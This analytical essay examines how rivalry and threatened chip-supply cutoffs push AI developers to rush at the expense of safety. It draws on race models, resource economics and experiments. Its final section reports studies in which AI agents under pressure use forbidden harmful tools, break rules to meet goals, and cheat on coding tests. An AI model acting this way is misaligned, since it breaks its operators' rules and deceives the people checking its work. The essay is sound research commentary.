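Pacing is worth more than racing if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing. The discount rate does not affect this condition. An impatient firm cares less about both future growth and the future profits that a disaster would destroy, and with a constant hazard the two effects cancel exactly.

Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last. Above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.

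Impatience starts to matter when the hazard grows as capability pulls further ahead, because the worst danger then comes late in the race and an impatient firm gives it less weight. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a discount rate of 3, the rising danger is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, so both pacing and racing are possible. Repeating the calculation with a discount rate of 8 gives an equivalent hazard of 0.41, which is below the lower cutoff, so only racing is possible. Pacing stops being possible at a discount rate of about 6.5, more than twice the original rate.

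This supports part of the claim about threatened cutoffs, since a steady chance of losing everything would act much like a higher discount rate. But impatience has to rise a long way in this example before it changes the outcome. Both firms also become impatient together, whereas a supplier might threaten only one. And neither firm decides how much safety work to do. Safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever they choose, so a firm that hurries gets ahead of it without cutting any safety work. The result therefore bears more on the schedule link than on the safety link.

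Firms' ability to see each other's progress also matters. If a firm keeps new models hidden for a while, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing lasts only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a related race in which a firm that stops can never restart. When news of a rival's progress is very unreliable, both firms may race until disaster is certain. If each firm has too little trust that the other is rational, they do so in every equilibrium.

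Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race in their model more dangerous. Their result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because their teams choose only once, so they can only use information to learn how much they would gain from taking risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, so they can also use information to punish a rival that tries to pull ahead. Real developers can react, though slowly, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's assumption more realistic. It also supports the worry that a rival may speed up when a project is hidden from it.

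### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Time is measured in months. Each of three companies decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going slowly gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, which makes later models less dangerous, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer.

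The "value of a month" is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from arriving one month later. Cumulative hazard, H, is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If a month is worth 8.3 percent, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.083, to about 1.30, and the probability to about 73 percent.

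A company accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth enough, and how much is enough depends on whether it is racing. If one rule binds all three companies, a delay costs nobody its place in the race. The only cost is that profits arrive later, at a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, so any month worth more than 0.25 percent is worth taking. A racing company demands far more:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent

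N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. The first term is three times the discount rate because each company counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is a third of the industry's. The second term reflects the fear of losing the prize. The prize makes up half of what the companies stand to gain (π = 0.5), and each month of head start raises a company's odds against a rival by roughly 7.5 percent (κ).

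Racing companies put half their compute into capability research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they would spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the takeoff would last 30 months, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

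The model shows how valuable a head start must be if racing companies rush through the takeoff in 18 months, but it does not show that they would. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project that go into the model at the start, and the half share of compute is also an assumption. The importance of a head start is then set to whatever value makes racing companies choose the 18-month takeoff.

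The model does produce the outcome under a common rule, but that outcome depends on the same inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing company accepts any month worth more than 1.7 percent, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize's share of the added risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but if each company already counts the full danger that its own research adds, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of that gap.

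The most important input is how quickly safety research makes AI safer. If the research achieved nothing, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. Nobody has measured this rate for real safety research.

In the model, ordinary impatience accounts for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25 percent that a racing company demands, and the fear of losing to a rival accounts for the rest. Doubling the discount rate would raise the total to just 9 percent. But a serious threat to a developer's supply could amount to much more than 0.25 percent a month.

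In the model, companies race harder when the takeoff is shorter. If it would last 9 or 12 months at full speed, they put 95 percent of their compute, the maximum allowed, into capability research. The reason is the higher monthly risk rather than a deadline. A short takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so a company avoids more exposure by speeding up. The technology makes the takeoff shorter, and it does so for all three companies.

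The companies in the model cannot cut corners on safety research, because its share of their compute is fixed. When every company has to use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking compute away from customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 percent, but by less than if they had kept their old pace, because faster capability research leaves less time for safety research.

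The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses "deadline" in yet another sense, to mean a regulator's limit on how many months late a developer may reach each level of capability. The limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

### Can a shared catastrophe fail to deter anyone?

One might expect a large enough disaster to frighten everyone into slowing down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, argues that it might not. Two rivals can each deploy a powerful AI that is worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each of them D. In the simplest version the loser gets nothing, so the payoffs are:

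leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. The developer prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, regardless of the size of the disaster.

Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs each side 100. A developer then prefers leading to following if the AI is worth more than 20, but expects a profit from leading only if it is worth more than 120. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the AI is worth 60, for example, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, the expected losses are 480 and 500, so leading is still better by 20. The suicide region then runs from 20 to 1,020.

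The algebra is correct, but it assumes that if one developer waits, the other will certainly deploy an equally dangerous AI. In the first example, suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q if the developer waits, and that nothing happens otherwise. The average loss from waiting is then 50q, so the developer should wait if q is below 0.6. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000, it should wait unless it is at least 96 percent sure that the rival will deploy. A bigger disaster therefore does deter a developer, unless it is almost certain that its rival would deploy anyway.

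The cancellation also fails if waiting makes the AI safer. Suppose the rival would deploy a little later, after more safety research, which raises the chance of a safe AI from 50 to 60 percent. If a disaster means a loss of 100, the developer still prefers to lead. If it means a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 400 from following and 480 from leading, so the developer waits. In the paper's model, safety does improve with research time, but the paper compares leading and following at a single moment, so the follower gains nothing from a delay.

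Fear of a catastrophe can also make developers hurry. A developer that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra motive to deploy first, and this motive grows with the size of the possible disaster. The paper calls this the "saviour's trap". If both rivals believe their own AI is safer, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

Other models give more reason to expect restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. It replies that their work models the choice before a race begins, while the rivals in its own model are already racing. This distinction narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because developers that have started racing can still slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*,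 a high enough shared hazard rules out constant racing, because the danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone and that firm can reduce it by slowing down.

The disagreement is about whether one developer's restraint changes the danger. When two rivals are about to deploy similar systems, it may change very little, and the suicide region is a reasonable warning. The warning applies less well to a developer whose main fear is losing its chips. If no rival is close behind, the AI this developer decides not to rush may not be built for years, so the full harm of a disaster counts against hurrying.

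## What changes when a supply cutoff is added to the models

A small invented example can show what the threat of a cutoff would add to the race models. It uses only the standard economics of choosing between uncertain payoffs.

A developer with no rival wants to build a particular AI system. Careful work takes 24 months, and cutting corners shortens that to 16, making the work 1.5 times as fast. Cutting corners also brings a probability p of a disaster that leaves the developer with nothing, a risk that careful work doesn't have. The finished system is worth V, but if the supply ends before it is finished, the developer gets only a fallback value, U. Finishing early has no value in itself, so without a threat to its supply, the developer would not accept any risk.

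### A cutoff on a known date

If the supply will end in month 30, both routes finish in time. Careful work earns V and rushed work earns (1 − p)V on average, so the developer has no reason to rush.

If the supply will end in month 20, only rushed work finishes. Careful work earns only the fallback, worth U. Rushing earns V if it succeeds and has a probability p of failing, so it is better whenever (1 − p)V is greater than U. The developer will therefore accept any risk below 1 − U/V, which is 50 percent if U is half of V. With no fallback (U = 0), the developer would rush for any chance of success.

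If the supply will end in month 12, the developer can't finish in time whether it rushes or works carefully. Rushing would only risk losing U, which the developer keeps if it works carefully, so it no longer has a reason to rush.

A known cutoff date therefore gives this developer a reason to cut corners only if it falls between months 16 and 24, so postponing the cutoff can make safety worse. Moving it from month 12 to month 20 would create that reason, and moving it again to month 30 would remove it.

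### A cutoff on an unknown date

Now suppose that the supply could end at any time, with a constant cutoff hazard, h. The chance that it lasts t months is e^(−ht). The developer can count on U and gains a further V − U if the supply lasts long enough, so the two routes are worth:

careful: U + (V − U)e^(−24h)

rushed: (1 − p) × [U + (V − U)e^(−16h)]

The accepted risk is the value of p that makes them equal:

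accepted risk = 1 − [U + (V − U)e^(−24h)] / [U + (V − U)e^(−16h)]

| Cutoff hazard per month | Chance that careful work finishes | Chance that rushed work finishes | Accepted risk if U = 0 | Accepted risk if U is half of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 85% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 30% | 45% | 33% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 20% | 55% | 9% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 80% | 3% |

The accepted risk keeps rising with the hazard when there is no fallback, but with a fallback worth half of V it rises, then falls, and never exceeds 11 percent. At a hazard of 20 percent, rushing improves the chance of finishing by only about three percentage points, which hardly justifies risking a good fallback.

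The fallback also determines whether the distance to the goal matters. If U is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−8h), which depends only on the hazard and the eight months saved. At a hazard of 5 percent, a developer that needs 60 months, or 52 if it rushes, would then accept the same 33 percent risk. Rushing only raises its chance of finishing from 5 to 7 percent, but it has nothing else to lose. With a fallback worth half of V, it would accept only a 2 percent risk.

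A known cutoff date creates strong pressure to rush only if it falls within a narrow range, while an uncertain date creates weaker pressure over a much wider range. With a constant hazard of 5 percent a month, the supply lasts 20 months on average. If the fallback is worth half of V, the developer accepts a 10 percent risk under this hazard, compared with 50 percent if it knows the supply will end in month 20. But it also accepts a 9 percent risk when the uncertain date averages 30 months and a 10 percent risk when it averages 12 months, although a known cutoff at either date would give it no reason to rush.

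These results depend as much on the time actually saved by cutting corners as on the severity of the threat. If rushing saves 1.2 months instead of eight, the accepted risk at a 5 percent monthly hazard and no fallback falls from 33 to 6 percent. When this risk is small, it roughly equals the monthly hazard multiplied by the months saved. The window in which a known cutoff date creates pressure also shrinks from eight months to 1.2.

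The example counts only the developer's own losses. With a 5 percent hazard and no fallback, the developer would accept a 10 percent risk instead of 33 percent if a disaster also harmed others and it weighed that harm as heavily as the prize.

In Han and colleagues' model of a short race between two developers, the accepted risk was 78 percent at the same speed gain. Without a rival, the supply threat would match that only if the hazard were about 19 percent a month, which would give the supply a one in ten chance of lasting a year. The comparison is rough because the two models define success differently, but it suggests that fear of a rival can be a much stronger reason to rush than a moderate threat to supply.

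A developer can also try to reduce the hazard of a cutoff. Halving a 10 percent hazard would raise the careful project's chance of finishing from 9 to 30 percent. Rushing would raise it only to 20 percent and would add a risk of disaster.

### When the disaster would strike

The formula probably overstates the risk of disaster, because it assumes that a rushed project bears the whole risk even if it loses its supply after a month. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three quarters of the danger in an 18-month takeoff comes in the last three months, so a project that stopped before then would avoid most of it.

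The next table compares three assumptions for a developer whose fallback is worth half of V. In each case, the accepted risk is the chance of disaster over a full 16 months of rushed work.

| Cutoff hazard per month | Whole risk applies even if the supply ends early | Risk builds up evenly and stops at the cutoff | Disaster can strike only after the system is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
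| 5% | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| 10% | 9% | 16% | 28% |
| 20% | 3% | 9% | 40% |

If only a finished system can cause a disaster, the risk the developer accepts no longer falls at high hazards. A developer that rushes and then loses its supply still has its whole fallback, so it risks the fallback only if it finishes. When a developer has no fallback, all three assumptions lead to the same result.

The right assumption depends on which corner a developer cuts. Skipping pre-release tests does most of its harm after release, but weak security or poor supervision of an AI system during development could cause a disaster at any time. The prediction that a desperate developer becomes careful again is therefore much less reliable than the prediction that a good fallback reduces the temptation to rush.

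### When a cutoff works like impatience

At a monthly discount rate of r, a prize of V that arrives in t months is worth Ve^(−rt) today. If the supply may also end at a constant hazard, and losing it would leave the developer with nothing, the prize is worth

Ve^(−rt) × e^(−ht) = Ve^(−(r + h)t)

The developer then chooses as if its discount rate were r + h. This result is common in economics. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, derives it for an oil owner who fears expropriation after a revolt. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, find the same effective discount rate for a firm that may lose a research prize to a competitor.

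*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. At that rate, the developer in the example would accept a risk of 2 percent out of impatience alone. Adding a cutoff hazard of 5 percent, with no fallback, raises the accepted risk to 34 percent. In the paper's race between three companies, the same hazard facing all three would raise what a month of delay has to be worth from 8.25 to 23.25 percent.

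Extra impatience does not always make developers move faster. It made no difference in Fudenberg and Koh's race with a constant risk of disaster, where firms earn profits throughout. The hypothetical developer earns everything at the end, so each month of waiting reduces its chance of earning anything. On this reasoning, a start-up that depends on one breakthrough should react more strongly to a threatened cutoff than a company with steady sales.

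The comparison with a discount rate also fails if current products keep running after the cutoff. A discount rate reduces the present value of all future income, while a stop to new deliveries puts at risk only the extra value the new chips would have brought, V − U. At a hazard of 5 percent, a developer that would keep 90 percent of V because it has a working data centre would accept a risk of 2 percent, while one that would lose its only cloud provider and have nothing left would accept 33 percent.

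*Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches* (van der Ploeg, 2017) gives a similar result in a model of an oil owner who fears that a new government will start taking part of the revenue. The owner's response depends on the chance of that change and on how much value the oil would lose, rather than on the oil's whole value. With an interest rate of 4 percent and no threat, the owner pumps 8 percent of the remaining reserve each year. A 10 percent yearly chance of losing 40 percent of the revenue raises this to 13 percent. Putting the loss of all revenue into the same equations gives 28 percent. The partial loss therefore speeds up pumping only about a quarter as much as the total loss, and full compensation would remove the effect.

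Van der Ploeg also finds that owners pump more slowly if the government that takes the revenue may lose office. A developer that expects a lost supply to return is in a similar position, because that prospect raises the fallback value.

### Pumping faster and drilling less

In 1975, the economist Ngo Van Long analysed how the threat of nationalisation affects a mine or an oil field. The owner can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later at a higher price. If pumping costs nothing, waiting pays only if the price rises at least as fast as the interest rate. With a 4 percent interest rate and a 10 percent yearly chance of nationalisation, the price has to rise by 14 percent a year. Owners therefore sell more now, which lowers today's price and raises later prices by leaving less oil to sell, until the price does rise that fast.

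Owners may hurry to sell their oil even if nobody threatens to take it. Sinn's "green paradox" is that a plan to tighten climate policy gradually can speed up global warming. If oil companies expect carbon taxes or cheaper alternatives to depress future prices, they have a reason to sell sooner.

An expected policy speeds up extraction only if it tightens fast enough. If pumping costs nothing, a tax that takes the same share of the price every year does not affect timing, because owners cannot avoid it by waiting. A rising tax share makes them sell earlier. If pumping is costly, the tax rate has to grow faster than the discount rate multiplied by the share of costs in the price. Sinn puts average production costs at about 15 percent of the oil price in 2006. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the tax rate would then have to grow by more than 0.6 percent a year to speed up extraction. By analogy,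 a developer may have reason to hurry if it expects a chip restriction to tighten, but has little reason to if the restriction has already taken full effect.

Van der Ploeg also attributes the rush to the threat rather than the loss. Once the new government starts taking its share, the owner's pumping returns to its ordinary pace. Uncertainty does not always speed up extraction, though. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, found that not knowing when a new technology will arrive usually leads owners to deplete a small stock faster early on, but to conserve more if the stock is large.

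The results so far apply to oil that an owner can already pump. Finding more oil and building wells costs money up front, and the threat of losing the field makes that investment less attractive. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) includes both effects in one model. When the risk of expropriation rises, owners immediately pump more from existing wells. They also buy fewer pumps and pipelines, which raises costs and slows later production. If extraction needs a lot of equipment, the drop in investment outweighs the faster pumping, and the threat slows extraction in the long run. The published version (Deacon and Bohn, 2000) also finds that ownership risk slows resource use in some circumstances. In van der Ploeg's model, the threat both speeds up pumping and discourages exploration.

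A research project may resemble an undrilled field more than a working well. In Kamien and Schwartz's model, a firm does not know how much effort an invention will need, and it gets nothing if a rival finishes first. The threat of losing to a rival can stop the firm from starting a project it would otherwise have pursued. If the firm does start, it may spend less early and more later than it would have without a rival. Kamien and Schwartz could not prove that this shift always happens, but they showed that, under their assumptions, a firm that starts the project keeps increasing its spending until someone succeeds or its planning period ends.

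A higher threat of a cutoff can stop a developer from starting a project instead of making it rush. Suppose the invented developer must first buy a data centre that costs a quarter of V and would be worthless after a cutoff. At a hazard of 5 percent, the project is worth starting, because careful work has a 30 percent chance of finishing and rushed work has a 45 percent chance. At 10 percent, even rushed work has only a 20 percent chance, so the developer should not buy the data centre.

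The economics therefore predicts that a developer's response depends on what it has already bought. A developer that has its chips and is close to finishing has a reason to hurry, while one that still has to pay for most of its computing has a reason to invest less, move elsewhere or give up. If the second developer also dismissed safety staff, it might look reckless, but the shorter planning horizon would have led it to shrink the whole project, not only its safety work.

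### Chip time cannot be stored

Unlike oil left in the ground, which can be sold next year, computing time that goes unused today is lost. A developer that is short of computing probably keeps its chips busy already, so it cannot respond to a threatened cutoff by using them up faster, but it can change what it uses them for.

The closest equivalent to leaving oil in the ground is to spend chip time on work that will be useful later, such as some safety research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at each later level of capability by nearly two thirds. The research is worth less to a developer that may lose its supply before it can build models at those levels. At a cutoff hazard of 5 percent, a method that will be useful only in two years has a 30 percent chance of ever being useful to this developer.

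The same reasoning applies to ambitious capability research that would take years to produce benefits. A shorter planning horizon should therefore shift effort from long projects to short ones, whether or not they concern safety. Tests on a model that is about to launch are useful almost at once, so a shorter horizon gives a developer little reason to drop them. Long-term safety research looks more vulnerable than these tests, even if the developer never moves its launch date.

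### Competition for the same chips

A chip shortage can also reduce safety research even when there is no deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that racing companies use 45 percent of their computing to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

With these shares, a developer that lost one chip in twenty could keep serving customers and doing capability research at the same scale by taking every chip away from safety research. It might do so even if it expected no further losses and was under no time pressure, because customers bring in money and safety research usually does not. In the model, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing, so learning would slow by half.

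A developer could also spread the loss evenly. If it lost half its chips and kept each use's share the same, capability research would slow by only 29 percent, because progress in the model rises with the square root of the computing used. Safety learning would not slow at all, because in the model it depends on its share of the chips rather than their number. That seems too generous, since an experiment needs a certain number of chips regardless of their share of the total. Even if the number of chips mattered in the same square-root way, safety learning would slow by only about 15 percent, because half of it needs no chips. Safety would then gain ground on capability during the shortage. Whether scarcity harms safety work therefore depends on which use the developer protects.

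Timing can help distinguish this squeeze from rushing. A developer that rushes to beat a cutoff reduces its safety work while it still has its chips. A shortage reduces safety research when the chips run out or fail to arrive, and it tends to delay the next model rather than bring it forward. The two are harder to tell apart if the developer starts rationing early, for example by saving its computing budget for one last large training run.

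## What experiments show about rushing and risk

The race models have to include an assumption about how a developer weighs speed against danger. Experiments can test such assumptions by letting people choose between fast and careful work and changing one condition at a time. But researchers often vary the competition people face, which is different from the threat of a supply running out.

### A race between two players

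In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published the experiment closest to the race models, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and asked pairs of them to act as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps, the same speed gain as in Han and colleagues' model.

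Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the winner's share of Unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

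These rules make a narrow lead very valuable. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. If both players always play Safe, each earns 59 units. If one of them instead plays Unsafe once, that player wins outright, with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. So the players had a strong reason to take some risk even when the maximum was high.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected Unsafe play to depend on people's taste for risk, which they measured by asking each participant to choose one of six gambles. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did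 not predict what they did in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, whose members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The lower risk may have encouraged them, but the groups also differed in nationality. In this group, 69 percent came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum. The difference in Unsafe play was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

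The two researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants copied reckless rivals, with the odds of playing Unsafe about 2.3 times as high after a rival had done so. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that means about a 70 percent chance of playing Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a similar analysis that left out first-round choices. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, leaders were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. One likely reason is that people get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include those who favour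 it anyway. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effects of a rival's move and of race position both narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be reckless that a real developer would not have. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a participant who expected to lose could play Unsafe at no risk and collect the higher payment each round. A developer in second place can still release a dangerous model, and would bear some of the consequences. The copying result seems more likely to apply to real developers, since it depends less on this rule. However, most of the variation in people's choices remained unexplained.

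The experiment doesn't test a deadline. Every pair played under the same stopping rule, so the results don't show whether a shorter race would have made people less careful. The game's ending also differs from a supply cutoff. Whoever was ahead when the game stopped collected the prize, whereas a developer that loses its chips before finishing its system gets only its fallback value.

This experiment could be changed to test the effect of a threatened cutoff. The prize could go to anyone who completed 12 steps, which takes 12 Safe rounds or eight Unsafe ones. The researchers could tell some players that their moves would run out after round ten, and in each group have some play alone and others against a rival. If solo players with a cutoff played Unsafe much more often than solo players without one, the threat would be the cause. If the cutoff had this effect only on players with rivals,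 competition would be a better explanation.

### Answering with less evidence

Safety tests give developers evidence about a model before they decide whether to release it. Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex studied a much simpler version of that decision in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019). Participants saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether more of them were yellow or blue underneath. They could uncover one tile per second and guess whenever they liked. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost a point for a wrong one.

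In an experiment by Tiokhin and Derex with 260 participants, some played alone for 20 minutes. Others competed against the recorded guesses of an earlier participant, and earned nothing on a grid if that person had already guessed correctly. Competitors uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 5.0, and were seven percentage points less likely to be right. The journal approved the analysis plan before the data were collected, which makes this result more trustworthy than the exploratory findings about the AI race.

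To test whether competition might instead make people work harder, Tiokhin and Derex had half of the participants solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so that faster calculation let them gather evidence faster. Competitors took about as long over each problem as people playing alone, although the data could not rule out a small difference. They saved time by uncovering 3.1 fewer tiles, and they were again less accurate.

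Only the participants playing alone had a fixed time limit. The competitors could take as long as they needed to get through the same grids, yet they gathered less evidence. A rival can therefore create more hurry than a mild time limit, which fits the calculations in which rivalry raised the accepted risk more than a moderate threat to supply did.

The experiment is less informative about what a developer would choose to cut. Participants spent almost all their time uncovering tiles, so anyone in a hurry had to gather less evidence, whereas a developer has other ways to save time.

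### Working against the clock

Other experiments vary how much time people have. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) notes that most studies of risky choices find that people take more risks under time pressure. This gives some support to the idea that hurry makes people less careful. But laboratory deadlines last minutes or hours, and they can change a decision simply by leaving people too little time to think. A developer that expects to lose its chips in a year has plenty of time to think, so if it takes more risks, it probably does so as a deliberate policy.

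Software projects are a closer comparison, because they involve skilled people, long tasks and a testing stage near the end. Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers, selected from 5,414 sources. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done but did lower-quality work. Researchers most often noticed the effects during quality assurance, which includes testing.

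Testers under time pressure can find more defects per hour but fewer in total. Suppose a tester finds 20 defects in ten hours. If the manager allows only six hours, the tester may skip the slow checks and find 15. The rate rises from 2 to 2.5 defects an hour, but customers get a product with five more defects. An AI company that judged its safety team by the number of tests completed per week could likewise see an improvement while learning less about its model.

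Time pressure may also change which tests people think of. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* reports a set of related experiments in which software testers tended to design tests that would confirm that a program worked as specified. Time pressure strengthened this tendency, but the results varied between sites, and the researchers could not explain why. They recommend automating the confirming tests so that people can concentrate on the others.

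Similarly, a hurried red team might run every standard evaluation on its list but spend less effort inventing new attacks. An outsider who checked only whether the company had completed its usual tests would miss the change.

Some time pressure can help. People short of time may concentrate on essentials and avoid polishing work that is already good enough, though they may also choose a quick fix that causes trouble later. Kuutila and colleagues describe research that distinguishes urgent but achievable work from impossible schedules. They cite the ground crew of the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft, who performed exceptionally well under extreme time pressure. Experience also matters. In one accounting study they cite, professionals improved under time pressure while students got worse.

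These findings complicate the earlier calculation, in which a developer had no reason to rush towards a known cutoff date that it could not beat. That calculation assumes that managers know whether they can beat the date. Managers who refuse to accept that it is out of reach might set an impossible schedule, which is the kind of pressure most likely to harm the work. A cutoff that an experienced team could only just beat might help the team concentrate and do little damage.

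Another reason for caution in applying these findings to supply cutoffs is that the time pressure has a different cause. According to Kuutila and colleagues, software teams usually run short of time because someone underestimated the work. A company that plans badly may also test badly, so the link between hurry and poor quality in studies of real projects may partly reflect weak management. A threatened supply cutoff can hit a well-run company just as easily as a badly run one.

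It is also unclear from the review how much time rushing saves. Most empirical studies found higher productivity under pressure, but in most software planning models, compressing the schedule increases the total hours needed. Both could be true if people work faster at first and then have to repair their mistakes. Time spent on repairs would reduce an AI developer's speed gain, and therefore the risk it would accept for that gain.

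### Race games with expert players

Researchers can also study a threatened cutoff through tabletop games, in which players take the parts of governments and companies, respond to events and discuss their choices. MIRI describes exercises of this kind with American and Chinese players. These games can reveal responses that a race model leaves out, because players can bargain, hide equipment or attack a rival instead of choosing only between speed and safety.

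A game is a poor guide to how often each response would happen in reality. Organisers usually run it with a few small groups, and one forceful player can steer a whole group. If the organisers base the rules on an assumption that skipping evaluations saves six months and rarely causes harm, players will probably skip them, and the result will mostly reflect that assumption.

Organisers could learn more by running the same scenario many times and telling only half of the teams that their chip deliveries would stop in a year. They could compare how often each group cut testing, stockpiled chips or tried to negotiate. People who have worked on model releases would be especially useful as players, since they could explain which tests they would drop first and how much time that would save.

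### AI agents under pressure

AI companies now give much of their coding and a growing share of their research to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A hurried developer may include its deadline in the agents' instructions. If the agents respond by breaking rules or faking test results, safety work could get worse without any manager deciding to cut it.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks that an agent could complete with either a safe tool or a forbidden, harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Those about time moved the deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour, while those about resources left the agent with less and less computing power and memory. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 19 percent of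 tasks before any message and in 47 percent by the end. The final rate was 46 percent for time pressure and 48 percent for loss of resources.

This experiment's design mixes pressure with repeated failure, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that deadlines and shortages lead agents to break rules. Every message gave the agent up to 12 more turns in which it could see the safe tool fail again and use the forbidden one. Sehwag and colleagues also tested messages that offered the agent more influence, and these led to forbidden tool use in 43 percent of tasks. Such similar results suggest that failure and persistence may have mattered more than the deadline. A control group that received the same number of neutral reminders would help settle this.

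Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents goals that conflicted with their rules. One agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It booked a flight and cited the urgency. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 71 percent of the rule checks under low pressure and 55 percent under high pressure, while its rate of achieving the goal rose from 61 to 69 percent. The high-pressure tasks were often impossible to complete within the rules, so the drop does not measure the effect of urgency alone. But Jiang and Tang report that agents refused to break the rule when given the same impossible task without urgent language.

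Newer work gives less reason to blame pressure. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five recent models 20 coding tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass them all. Two Claude models never cheated, while the other three cheated in 65 to 86 percent of attempts. Telling the models that they had failed repeatedly, or threatening to shut them down, had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Without removing any pressure, Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the instructions took priority over the tests. No model cheated in the 280 further attempts, which also included two more models.

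Ozer and Nti included time pressure only in questions that asked models what they would do. When the models answered as themselves, they chose a shortcut in one of 700 cases across all levels of pressure. Such answers are a poor guide to behaviour. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in the questions but cheated in 86 percent of its coding attempts.

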